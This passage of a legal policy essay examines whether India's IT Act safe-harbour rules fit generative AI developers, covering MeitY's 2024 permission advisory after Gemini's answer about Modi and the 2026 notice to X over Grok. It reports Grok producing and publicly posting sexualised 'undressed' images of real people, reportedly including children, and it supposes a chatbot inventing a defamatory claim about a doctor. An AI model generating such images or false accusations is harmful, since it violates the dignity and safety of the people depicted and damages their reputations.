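# Whether platform safe-harbour law fits developers of generative AI models

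## How platform safe harbour works and how model developers differ from platforms

In internet law, safe harbour is an exemption from liability for content made by others. It protects the company behind a forum, video site or search engine when a user posts something defamatory, obscene or otherwise unlawful, but the company can usually lose the exemption by failing to meet its conditions. India's exemption is in section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act). The European Union's Digital Services Act has separate exemptions for services that carry, cache or host other people's content. In the United States, Section 230, enacted in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others provide.

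Generative AI models, which write text or make images on request, fit awkwardly into this scheme because the company's own system produces the content. India's government has nonetheless applied its platform rules to AI companies. Whether those rules suit them depends a good deal on the wording of the IT Act, which Parliament last substantially amended in 2008, long before such chatbots existed.

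### The bargain behind the exemption

A newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, so the law can fairly hold the paper liable for what it prints. To avoid liability for its users' posts, the operator of a forum with millions of users would have to check each post before it appeared, which is unworkable at that scale, or delete whatever looked risky, including a good deal of lawful speech. Safe harbour exempts the operator from liability for what users write, as long as it takes no part in writing the posts and removes unlawful material once it knows of it. The injured person can still pursue whoever wrote the post.

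India adopted its present exemption after a criminal case showed the need for one. In 2004 a user of the auction site Bazee.com listed a CD containing an indecent video. Police arrested the seller and the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj, and both faced the same charges, according to a timeline by the Delhi research institute ICRIER. Parliament amended the IT Act in 2008 to exempt intermediaries from liability for third-party information. The government issued rules in 2011 on what an intermediary must do to claim the exemption, and replaced them in 2021, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*.

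### Intermediary and originator

Only an intermediary can claim the exemption. Section 2(1)(w) of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* (Income Tax Department online copy) defines an intermediary, "with respect to any particular electronic records", as anyone who receives, stores or transmits the record "on behalf of another person", or who supplies "any service with respect to that record". Its examples include telecom and internet providers, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, auction sites, marketplaces and cyber cafes.

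This definition applies to each record separately. A newspaper company is an intermediary for readers' comments under an article but not for the article itself. So it makes little sense to ask whether a company is an intermediary in general, although politicians and journalists often do. The words "on behalf of another person" matter most for AI because they imply that the record is someone else's.

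The counterpart is the originator. Under section 2(1)(za) this is a person who "sends, generates, stores or transmits any electronic message", or who causes a message to go through any of those steps "to any other person". The definition ends by excluding intermediaries, so nobody can be both for the same item. Storing and transmitting appear in both definitions, and what separates the two roles there is whether the person acts for someone else. Generating appears only in the definition of originator. (The 2008 amendment changed "message" to "record" for intermediaries and left "message" standing for originators, a mismatch from which a court would probably draw little.)

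Section 11 of the Information Technology Act also attributes an electronic record to the originator if it came from an information system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 11 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). The section belongs to a chapter on sending and acknowledging electronic records, and its drafters were presumably thinking of automatic order confirmations. Still, under the Act a sender cannot disown a message merely because a machine sent it.

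### Section 79, condition by condition

Under section 79(1), an intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information, data, or communication link" that it hosts or makes available. An explanation at the end of the section defines third-party information as "any information dealt with by an intermediary in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is nearly circular, so a court has to go back to the definition of an intermediary in section 2(1)(w).

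The conditions begin with a test of neutrality, which a service can meet in two ways. Either its function is "limited to providing access to a communication system", as with a broadband provider, or it does not start the transmission, select who receives it, or "select or modify the information" that it carries. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, 2023) points out that these last three requirements match the rule which the EU's older E-Commerce Directive applied to "mere conduits". The directive had a second, easier rule for hosts, which did not have to be passive carriers so long as they removed unlawful content when they learned of it. Section 79 has no such rule, so on its text an Indian host must both pass the neutrality test and remove content on notice.

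Taken literally, the neutrality condition would disqualify most social networks, because they delete and rank posts, but in practice it has not. The 2021 rules provide that removing prohibited content does not breach the condition, and Kakkar and colleagues knew of no platform that had lost safe harbour for interfering with content. They thought it unclear whether a recommendation algorithm "selects" information, and found no court ruling on the point. Some officials now think it does. One told Business Standard that a service which ranks and promotes posts "is no longer just a pipeline" (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). The same officials accept that withdrawing such a service's protection would require an amendment to the Act.

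Section 79(2)(c) also requires the intermediary to observe "due diligence while discharging his duties under this Act" and to follow any other guidelines the central government prescribes. These guidelines are the IT Rules of 2021, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes and amends. They require intermediaries to retain certain data, cooperate with the police and report security incidents. Social media services with more than five million Indian users must also appoint compliance and grievance officers in India and publish transparency reports. The due diligence condition is the executive's main means of regulating intermediaries, because MeitY can add duties under it without going back to Parliament.

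The government's power to set due-diligence rules for platforms has limits. In 2022 MeitY proposed that platforms "ensure compliance" with their own terms of service, which could have meant that a platform would lose its protection over a single unlawful post. Kakkar and colleagues argued that this reading would make section 79(1) pointless, since the exemption exists for services on which unlawful posts appear, and that rules made under an Act cannot override it. Their argument seems right, and it applies to any later rule that would turn due diligence into a guarantee of results.

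Section 79(3) then withdraws the exemption in two situations. The first is when the intermediary has "conspired or abetted or aided or induced" the unlawful act. The second is when, "upon receiving actual knowledge" or after the government notifies it that material on its systems is being used to commit an unlawful act, it "fails to expeditiously remove or disable access to that material". The intermediary must also preserve the evidence.

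### What counts as knowing

Under the 2011 rules, a complaint from another user was enough to establish that a platform had "actual knowledge". Deleting the post did the platform no harm, while keeping it put the platform's immunity at risk if it had misread the law. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says that, given this incentive, platforms of all sizes often honour invalid requests. According to one early study, most such requests came from businesses trying to hurt competitors.

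The Supreme Court changed this in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015 by reading "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge of a court order. It kept the Act's other trigger, notice from the government. A private complaint is no longer enough, according to WILMap's summary of the holding, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*. The 2021 rules adopted the same reading, with exceptions for copyright and for intimate images published without consent, where a complaint alone obliges the platform to act.

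Kakkar and colleagues note the burden the judgment places on victims, who must now find the time and money to obtain an order. Sai Deepak (2015), in *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court*, welcomed the narrowing of "actual knowledge" but objected that the Court still let a government agency do a judge's work by triggering removal with its own notice. X Corp, which runs the social network X, later challenged this power. According to the court record on Indian Kanoon, it asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that only section 69A, which has its own procedure, gives the government power to issue blocking orders, and that section 79(3)(b) does not. The court dismissed the petition in September 2025.

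### What a company loses with its safe harbour

Section 79 is a defence, so losing it does not by itself make an intermediary liable. Kakkar and colleagues write that a court can penalise an intermediary only if a claimant or prosecutor establishes that the content was illegal, that the intermediary bears secondary liability for hosting it, and that section 79 does not apply. Breaking the IT Rules settles only the third point. Ministers' statements, read closely, are consistent with this. In August 2026 L. Murugan, a junior minister, told Parliament that intermediaries which break the rules lose the exemption and face action "as provided under any extant law", according to Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026), which implies that an existing law must also apply.

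Deciding whether a platform is liable can take many years. In 2008, a complainant in India began criminal defamation proceedings against Google over posts on Google Groups. The courts spent more than a decade deciding whether to dismiss the case before trial, and the Supreme Court finally sent it to trial. When Kakkar and colleagues wrote, no Indian court had definitively held a platform liable for hosting a user's unlawful content.

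Officials nevertheless often speak as if losing safe harbour were itself the punishment. MeitY wrote to Twitter in such terms more than once. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose its protection unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for Meta's brief removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's reels, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). The threat fits the statute badly, because Section 79 protects a company against liability for what it hosts, and the committee objected to Meta taking something down. Kakkar and colleagues had made the general point about a rule that requires large platforms to notify users before removing their posts. They argued that a platform no longer hosts a post it has deleted, so losing immunity for that post has almost no effect on it.

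The threat is still real because Indian law has a wide range of speech offences and, under the 2021 rules, a large platform's compliance officer can be held personally liable. A company may well comply rather than test the matter in court.

### What a model developer does

A model developer starts by gathering a very large amount of text, and often images, sound and computer code. It trains a neural network on this material by having the network predict the next fragment of text and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, after each error. The developer then trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. The resulting file of numbers can reproduce some passages from the training material, but it is not an archive of that material, and an engineer cannot open it and delete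 a sentence.

A developer can release a model through its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also sell access through a programming interface, or API, which lets other firms' software send prompts to the developer's servers and receive the answers. Or it can publish the model's weights for anyone to download. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, which can undo its safety training, and the developer cannot shut off their copies.

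Answering a prompt works in much the same way in each case. The software combines the user's words with standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and sometimes adds pages from a web search. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different wording each time. Nobody at the company reads the answer before the user does.

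Several parties can thus stand behind one sentence, and they differ in what they can do about it afterwards.

| Role | What it does | What it can do about a harmful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides how to release it | Retrain, filter or withdraw a model on its own servers; it cannot recall downloaded weights |
| Deployer | Builds the model into a service and writes its standing instructions | Change the instructions, add filters or switch models |
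| Platform | Stores and displays what users post | Delete the post or suspend the account |
| User | Writes the prompt and decides what to do with the answer | Leave it unpublished, or delete their own post |

One company can hold several of these roles. A social network with a built-in chatbot is a platform for its users' posts and a deployer for the chatbot's replies. It is also the developer if it trained the model.

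Indian statutes do not draw these distinctions. Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, in *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a report from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, reviewed eight of them and found no structured way of dividing responsibility among those who design, train, integrate and deploy an AI system. The IT Act and the consumer law largely assume a single identifiable culprit. Menon and colleagues expect that sometimes nobody will be held responsible for a harm, and sometimes one party will be held responsible for all of it because the law does not recognise the others.

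The government has declined to settle the question with a general rule. In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether guidelines would separate systems that lead users to other people's content from systems that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided", its functions and the applicable law. That is a defensible reading of section 2(1)(w), but developers still cannot tell from it whether they are intermediaries.

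### One sentence, written twice

Suppose the sentence "Dr Rao lost her licence for selling prescriptions" is false. Indian law recognises both civil and criminal defamation.

In the first version, a man named Arun posts the sentence about Dr Rao on a forum. Arun is the originator, and the forum is an intermediary for this record because it stores and transmits the post on his behalf. Arun wrote the words and started the transmission, and the readers are whoever visits the page. The forum therefore has safe harbour if it has kept up its due diligence. It keeps that protection even if Dr Rao sends an angry letter, but it must remove the post promptly if a court orders it to. If it refuses, Dr Rao may sue it, but she must still prove that the sentence defames her and that the forum is legally responsible for it. The forum's defence would be weaker only if its algorithm had pushed the post to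 thousands of people who never looked for it, because her lawyer could then argue that the forum had selected the receivers.

Suppose Bina instead asks a chatbot why Dr Rao closed her practice, and the chatbot writes the same sentence. One company trained the model and runs the app. It is unclear on whose behalf the company stored or transmitted this record, since Bina only asked a question and wrote nothing about a licence. The company can argue that its whole service consists of processing Bina's request, and that "any service with respect to that record" is broad language. But the prompt and the answer are different records, and the company's system generated the answer.

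Some critics would call Bina the originator. Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* reports their argument that the user's prompt supplies the intent and the AI is only an advanced tool. That is persuasive where Bina dictates the accusation and asks for a polished version. It is much weaker where Bina asks an innocent question and the accusation is new to her. The text gives it little help either, since an originator who causes a message to go out causes it to go "to any other person", and this answer went only to Bina. The model cannot be the originator in its own right, because the Act speaks of persons. That leaves the company. The Calcutta High Court leaned this way about ChatGPT in *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*, a provisional view on a question it called "complicated and vexed" and left for trial, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*

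Suppose the company does meet the definition of an intermediary. It has a fair case that Bina initiated the transmission and chose herself as the only receiver. It would find it far harder to show that it did not "select or modify the information", because the system chose every word. The company might argue that selecting means choosing among other people's content, or that a statistical process with no human in it selects nothing. Neither argument is absurd, and the second would also help platforms defend their ranking algorithms. The outcome would also depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. If it had quoted a newspaper page word for word with a link, it would resemble a search engine, which the Act expressly lists as an intermediary. If it had paraphrased the page incorrectly, the error would have come from the chatbot.

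Removal also raises a practical difficulty. If Dr Rao obtains an order and the company deletes the answer from Bina's history, the model may still write the same sentence when another user asks the same question. The statute does not specify whether "that material" means the stored answer or the model's tendency to produce it. A filter on Dr Rao's name would probably work, but it would also block true statements about her. Complicity is a poor fit because it presupposes an unlawful act by someone else, and there may be no such person in this case.

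Even if the company fails all these tests, Dr Rao must still prove defamation. In a criminal case, the prosecution must also address the state of mind of a company whose staff never saw the sentence.

The analysis changes again if the developer and the deployer are separate firms. Suppose a health website runs the chatbot through the developer's API. The developer then has a better claim to be acting on behalf of another person, the website, much as a web host does, though its servers still composed the sentence. If the website had instead downloaded open weights and run the model on its own machines, the developer would lose that claim. It would not have received the prompt, stored the answer or provided any service with respect to either, so section 2(1)(w) would not describe it. To call it the originator, a court would have to find that publishing the weights "causes" a message that someone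 else's computer composes months later. The developer would also have nothing to remove under section 79(3)(b), which concerns material on a computer resource "controlled by the intermediary". Any claim Dr Rao has against that developer would have to be in negligence or product liability, and Menon and colleagues find Indian law unclear on whether an AI model is a product.

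## India's 2024 advisory requiring permission for under-tested models

On 1 March 2024, in a two-page letter about the duties of platforms, MeitY told internet companies to get the government's permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. This requirement was close to a licensing regime for chatbots, but MeitY dropped it two weeks later, after start-up founders and lawyers had attacked it.

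### From deepfakes to Gemini

The letter followed up an advisory of 26 December 2023 on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, described the advisory to Parliament in MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Platforms were to remind users at every login what content rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules prohibits, and to find and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. The ministry warned that platforms that did not comply would lose their exemption under section 79(1). Rule 3(1)(b) covers eleven kinds of content, and the December advisory applied it in the usual way, to material that users post and the company polices.

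In February 2024 a user of X posted screenshots in which Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the South China Morning Post. Scroll's *Only ‘large platforms’ need Centre’s permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024) reports that Gemini called the same question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, complex and highly contested. Chandrasekhar responded on X that these were "direct violations" of rule 3(1)(b) and broke several provisions of the criminal code, according to Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool’s response on Modi* (2024).

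Rule 3(1)(b) covers what an intermediary's users do with its systems, and the user here had only asked a question. The accusation assumed that the rule also covers Gemini's own answers. Chandrasekhar did not specify which of the rule's eleven kinds of content the answer was, and political bias is not one of them. Gemini's uneven treatment of the two leaders may well have been a fault, but Google was responsible for it because its system wrote the text.

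Google told an Indian newspaper that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. A few days later MeitY made "unreliable" one of the words that triggered its permission requirement. The letter does not mention Gemini, but the press and lawyers immediately connected the two, including the law firm JSA in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). Chandrasekhar also connected them. On 2 March he called the episode "very embarrassing" and said that describing a platform as under trial was "certainly not an excuse to escape from prosecution", according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* (2024).

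### The text of 1 March

MeitY addressed its letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms" and began by complaining that they were neglecting their due diligence.

The advisory's first clause told intermediaries and platforms to ensure that AI models "on or through its computer resource" did not let users post or share content that rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, or otherwise break the IT Act. This mostly restated an existing duty, although "ensure" requires a result, whereas the December advisory had asked for reasonable efforts. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a media-law site, asked whether a user who types something unlawful into a chatbot has uploaded unlawful content and put the company in breach.

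The second clause, issued weeks before a general election, prohibited "any bias or discrimination" and any threat to "the integrity of the electoral process". MeitY defined neither. Arya Tripathy, a lawyer, doubted that anyone could fully comply with the ban on bias. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, gives the example that a bias test designed for English would not work in Indian languages with gendered nouns. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a true statement about a politician could threaten an election, which was a fair question after the Gemini affair.

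The advisory required companies to obtain "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making under-tested or unreliable models available, and to label the output with its "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability". Companies could also use a "consent popup" to warn users.

A fourth clause required companies to tell users, through their terms of service, that unlawful content could lead to its removal, account suspension or punishment.

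MeitY also wanted labels or permanent metadata on synthetic text, sound and images that might serve as misinformation or deepfakes. The metadata had to make it possible to identify the tool, the user and the "creator or first originator". Tripathy thought that this could cover a large share of everything people generate with a prompt, at considerable cost, and recalled the technical trouble that WhatsApp had had with tracing messages to their source. (India has since put labelling duties into binding rules.)

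The letter ended with a warning of prosecution and a demand for compliance "with immediate effect", so a company whose model was already online had no time to obtain permission. The letter also set a fifteen-day deadline for sending MeitY a status report. Some reports mistakenly described this as the deadline for compliance.

### What survived on 15 March

The replacement kept most of the original letter but removed the part that caused the uproar. The table is based on the comparisons in JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) and Chambers' *Investing in AI in India*, a note by two lawyers at S&R Associates.

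| Provision of 1 March | Fate on 15 March |
|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Gone |
| Label warning that output may be wrong | Kept |
| Optional consent pop-up | Kept, with equivalent mechanisms allowed |
| No content unlawful under the IT Act or IT Rules | Widened to content unlawful under any law in force |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Kept |
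| Notice to users about the consequences of unlawful content | Kept |
| Metadata on potential misinformation and deepfakes | Kept, and extended to whoever later alters the content |
| Status report within 15 days | Gone |
| Warning of prosecution | Kept |

Chambers reads the new text on metadata as dropping the duty to identify the first originator, while JSA reads it as keeping that duty and extending it to whoever later edits the content.

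MeitY sent the new version to eight large services, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* lists them as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. It also reports that the permission requirement still applied to these eight, but the other accounts of the text contradict this. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is not on the list.

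### An approval requirement without an approval process

MeitY never explained what made a model "under-testing" or "unreliable". A developer can finish testing a model, at least in principle, but unreliability is a matter of degree, and every language model sometimes states falsehoods. MeitY partly conceded this by telling companies to label the *inherent* fallibility of the output, which more testing cannot remove. On that reading, a model would always be unreliable and need permission, however carefully its developer had tested it.

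A company also had no clear way to show that its model had been tested enough. Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard, certification, recognised laboratories or regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with real users). MeitY did not specify what an applicant should submit or who would assess it. Press coverage offered little more on the procedure than a suggestion, mentioned by the news site The Digital Insider, that developers might have to demonstrate their product to officials or put it through a stress test.

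The ministry also set no deadline for deciding on requests, so an official could have blocked a product indefinitely by not answering, and the company would have had no refusal to challenge in court. Developers change their models frequently, and the letter left unclear whether each new version needed new permission.

The advisory's permission clause did not say who had to apply. It required permission for the use of a model and for "its availability to the users on Indian Internet". Where a bank offered a chatbot built on another company's model, the requirement could have applied to the bank, the developer or both.

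### Which companies the ministers had in mind

Ministers tried to narrow the advisory within days. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, said the advisory applied to social media and not to platforms in healthcare and agriculture, according to The Wire (2024). He called it advice to "test your model before launching" and said it was not a regulatory framework.

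The letter contained none of these limits and was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, questioned the legal weight of posts from a minister's personal account. The nearest defined term in the IT Rules is "significant social media intermediary", a very large service whose main purpose is to let users interact with one another. Chambers thought the ministers probably meant this category, but noted that MeitY never wrote it into the text.

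That reading would have exempted a company with a chatbot as popular as Google's but no social network, which is odd because a chatbot prompted the requirement. People use a chatbot to talk to software rather than to each other, so a standalone chatbot is hardly a social media intermediary, however many users it has. Google came within the ministers' description because it owns YouTube.

### Whether an advisory can bind anyone

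The March advisory was a letter that the coordinator of MeitY's cyber law group signed and sent out, not a rule. The government had made the IT Rules under section 87 of the IT Act and notified them after public consultation. Amber Sinha, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, pointed out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024) that the advisory cited no power to demand permission. The government did not really disagree. According to Asia Financial, the Economic Times reported that the advisory was not legally binding and quoted Chandrasekhar calling it "the future of regulation".

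But MeitY put "due diligence" in the advisory's subject line, and due diligence is a condition of safe harbour, so the advisory may have indirect force. Rule 3 of the IT Rules sets out what an intermediary must do, and in the advisory the ministry explains what that means for AI. If a company ignores the explanation, a court may later agree with the ministry that the company broke the rule. Tripathy thought this risk serious enough to recommend that all intermediaries heed the 15 March version.

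The argument works for clauses that spell out an existing duty, such as telling users what they may not post. It fails for the permission clause, the most drastic in the letter, because rule 3 contains nothing about permission to launch software for MeitY to explain. Section 79(2)(c) does not support the clause either, because the guidelines it refers to must be "prescribed", which in the IT Act means prescribed by rules. MeitY's warning of prosecution was also narrower than the headlines suggested, because it applied to breaches of the Act and the IT Rules, not of the advisory itself.

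Chandrasekhar also presented permission as a benefit. He called it an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers", and in another post, which Republic World (2024) quoted, he advised major platforms to protect themselves with labels, consent and permission. Labels and consent might help a company show that it took care or that the user knew the risk. But Section 79 does not make a ministry's approval a defence, and approval would not have bound a judge hearing a defamation claim. A chatbot company that had permission would still have had to meet the section's neutrality condition.

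The threat of losing safe harbour was even weaker against a developer that is not an intermediary, because such a company has no safe harbour to lose and MeitY's due-diligence rules do not apply to it. MeitY may have meant to cover these companies with the word "platform", which neither the Act nor the IT Rules define. Tripathy thought that using the word to regulate companies outside the definition of an intermediary would be an overreach that they could challenge. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, was unsure whether the government's inclusion of AI companies would hold up, because the IT Rules do not explicitly mention AI models in defining either intermediaries or publishers. One lawyer interviewed for *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) complained that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin".

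MeitY could still have reached these developers through their customers. Tripathy expected intermediaries that used an outside model to pass the burden on to its developer by contract, through warranties about testing, audit rights and promises to cover losses. This is a realistic account of how large platforms buy software, but such contracts would do little about open-weight models, because people who download a model for free cannot demand an audit.

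MeitY continued to issue advisories. Mohanty and Sahu found the 15 March version still in force in November 2024, and Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms* reports that the ministry cited it in a later advisory on removing such content. However, when a member of Parliament asked about the dangers of generative AI in July 2024, the minister relied on the IT Rules and the loss of safe harbour and did not mention the advisories (MeitY, *Harms of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In March 2026 the ministry proposed amending the IT Rules to strengthen compliance with its "clarifications, advisories and directions", with public comments due by 14 April (MeitY, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). The proposal suggests that its advisories were not already binding.

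### The objections and the government's reasons

Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Other critics warned of a new "licence raj", the Indian name for the decades in which businesses needed official permits to produce or expand. Founders worried that start-ups, unlike large companies, might run out of money while they paid lawyers and waited for a ministry's answer.

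Exempting start-ups addressed that worry, but the Internet Governance Project argued that a rule based on size could hinder competition and would do nothing about the harm done by smaller companies' models. Its example was Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot that gave users answers full of errors and made-up information but drew much less attention than Gemini.

Chandrasekhar defended the advisory by arguing that companies should not experiment on the public and that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later." He denied that the government wanted control for itself, but thought it unhealthy to let every platform onto the Indian internet. His argument has considerable merit, since Google had released a product to a very large public and, when it went wrong, pointed out that it was unreliable. Sahay (2024), in *Under-testing AI Models*, likewise treated prior permission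 as a proactive safety measure. Some in government wanted to go further, and one official told Mohanty and Sahu that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks of AI.

Observers also disagree about what the retreat meant. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took it as evidence of agility. An official gave Mohanty and Sahu a less flattering account, suggesting that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This account comes from one anonymous source with an interest in defending the ministry, but it would explain why ministers began to qualify the text almost as soon as it was out.

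### A safety measure or a speech measure

The permission clause was both a safety measure and a speech control, but concern about speech explains more of it. Its wording was general, so it would have covered a model that recommended a lethal dose of medicine as well as one that insulted a politician. Vaishnaw's advice to test before launching is also sound safety practice. But MeitY did not ask for any test results. It also did not ask whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, or how the developer protected the weights from theft. The advisory's other clauses dealt with unlawful posts, elections, bias and deepfakes.

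The exemptions for healthcare and agriculture suggest more strongly that the worry was what chatbots tell voters. Exempting those sectors would make very little sense if the worry were that untested software would injure people, since a wrong answer about a drug or a pesticide can injure someone directly.

A permission requirement with no criteria can restrict speech even if officials never refuse anyone. A minister had just threatened prosecution over one answer about the prime minister, so companies could guess what the ministry might consider "unreliable" in a model. The easiest precaution would have been to train the model to avoid Indian politics altogether.

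### What a workable approval rule would have needed

Prior approval has precedents, since governments require it for medicines and aircraft. To require it for AI models, India would have needed a statute, or at least rules within the limits of one, that named the regulator and gave it power over model developers as developers. Addressing the requirement to intermediaries instead only added doubt about who was covered.

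The permission requirement would also have needed a trigger that a company could check for itself. Either user numbers or a technical measure would have been better than the advisory's term "unreliable". The number of users is easy to count and suits harms that grow with an audience, such as election misinformation, but it misses a powerful model with few users. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, or on measured abilities, tracks the dangers of frontier models more closely, though developers can exceed any fixed level within a year or two.

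The assessor would then need published tests and a deadline, and a company refused permission would need written reasons and a right of appeal. The law would have to say whether the company may launch its model if the deadline passes. For the most dangerous category, it seems right to keep the model back, provided that the regulator has enough skilled staff to make delays rare. Minor updates should not restart the process, so the rule would need to define a material change. India has since discussed advance notice for product changes. The assessor should have no say over political opinions in a model's answers, which courts can deal with under existing law.

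Tripathy compared the advisory with a lighter alternative, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required some AI developers to give the US government their safety test results but not to apply for a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Disclosure takes far less administration than approval and carries less risk of censorship, but it cannot by itself stop a launch. This matters more when the developer cannot undo the launch. Google could correct Gemini on its own servers within days, but it could not have corrected weights that people had already downloaded, so open-weight models have to be checked before release.

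## Grok's sexualised images and the threat to X's safe harbour

In January 2026 MeitY threatened X with the loss of its safe harbour over pictures made by Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI develops and X builds into its social network. Users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it had posted the results. The 2024 advisory had told every intermediary to seek permission for future launches, but this time the ministry wrote to one company about harm that had already happened and relied mainly on existing rules.

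### How the images appeared

Grok has an X account that answers users automatically, according to *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could send it a photograph with a short request, and it would publish an altered version. A woman in South Carolina posted a picture of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*.

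The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok made and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Musk wrote in mid-January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors. But researchers had found fully nude images of children as well as adults, and could easily get even more graphic pictures from Grok's own website, outside X, according to CyberScoop's *Grok undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI*.

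### The notice of 2 January

On 1 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of Parliament, complained to the IT minister that men were using fake accounts to post women's photos and prompt Grok to "minimise their clothing". The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes the complaint. MeitY sent its notice to X's chief compliance officer in India on 2 January.

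The notice, which *'Grave violation of dignity'* prints in full, gave X 72 hours to submit an "Action Taken Report". It reminded X of several duties under the IT Rules:

- to make reasonable efforts against unlawful content, and to remove it on a court order or government notice;
- to remove sexual images of a person within 24 hours of that person's complaint;
- to use automated tools or similar measures against the spread of such material;
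- to give the ministry information when it asks.

It also listed offences under the IT Act, the criminal code and the laws protecting children and women, and warned that failure to observe due diligence "shall result in the loss of the exemption from liability under section 79".

MeitY described Grok in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In most of the letter, Grok is a tool that users misuse, and X is the platform that should have stopped them. But the ministry also called Grok "developed by you" and ordered X to review how Grok processes prompts, generates answers and handles images, so that it would not generate nudity or sexualised content "in any form whatsoever". That order treats X as Grok's maker and goes beyond Indian obscenity law, under which a nude picture is not automatically obscene.

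The duties MeitY listed cover content on a platform and reporting to the government. As the notice summarises them, none governs what a model may generate. For the order to review Grok, the ministry cited only its powers "under the IT Act and the IT Rules" in general. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that neither the Act nor the Rules give MeitY the power to issue general compliance directions or advisories, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*. The ministry's demand for a report had a much firmer basis, because rule 4(9) lets it ask a large platform for information.

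### X's replies

X asked for more time, and MeitY moved the deadline to 7 January. Meanwhile, X's safety account announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's formal reply apparently made the same promise to punish users. Government sources called the reply long and detailed but "not adequate", because it lacked specifics on takedowns and on how X would prevent a repeat, according to Telangana Today's *Grok AI row* (2026). A second notice followed, and officials complained that X had still not explained what technical safeguards would stop Grok from creating such pictures, as Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports.

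By 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 posts, deleted more than 600 accounts and acknowledged lapses, according to unnamed government sources cited in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026). Only days earlier, X had insisted that it was "in compliance" with Indian law, according to an official cited in *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026).

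MeitY did not pursue the point in court. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, found the ministry's tone milder than in earlier disputes, including one in which it sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices. Sinha linked the change to the Trump administration's hostility to regulation of American technology companies. The Supreme Court Observer concluded that X had kept its immunity and that the government's preference for negotiation left the legal questions unresolved.

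PTI, the news agency behind Telangana Today's report, had meanwhile asked government sources whether safe harbour still applied. The sources answered that the immunity belongs to intermediaries like X and not to Grok, and that an intermediary that has broken the conditions loses it when a case reaches court. That is a sound reading of section 79, but it means that Grok had no exemption and that MeitY could not itself withdraw X's.

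### Request, image, post and spread

Section 79 applies differently to each of the four steps behind a single altered picture on X: a user requested it, the model generated it, the Grok account posted it, and X displayed the post to others.

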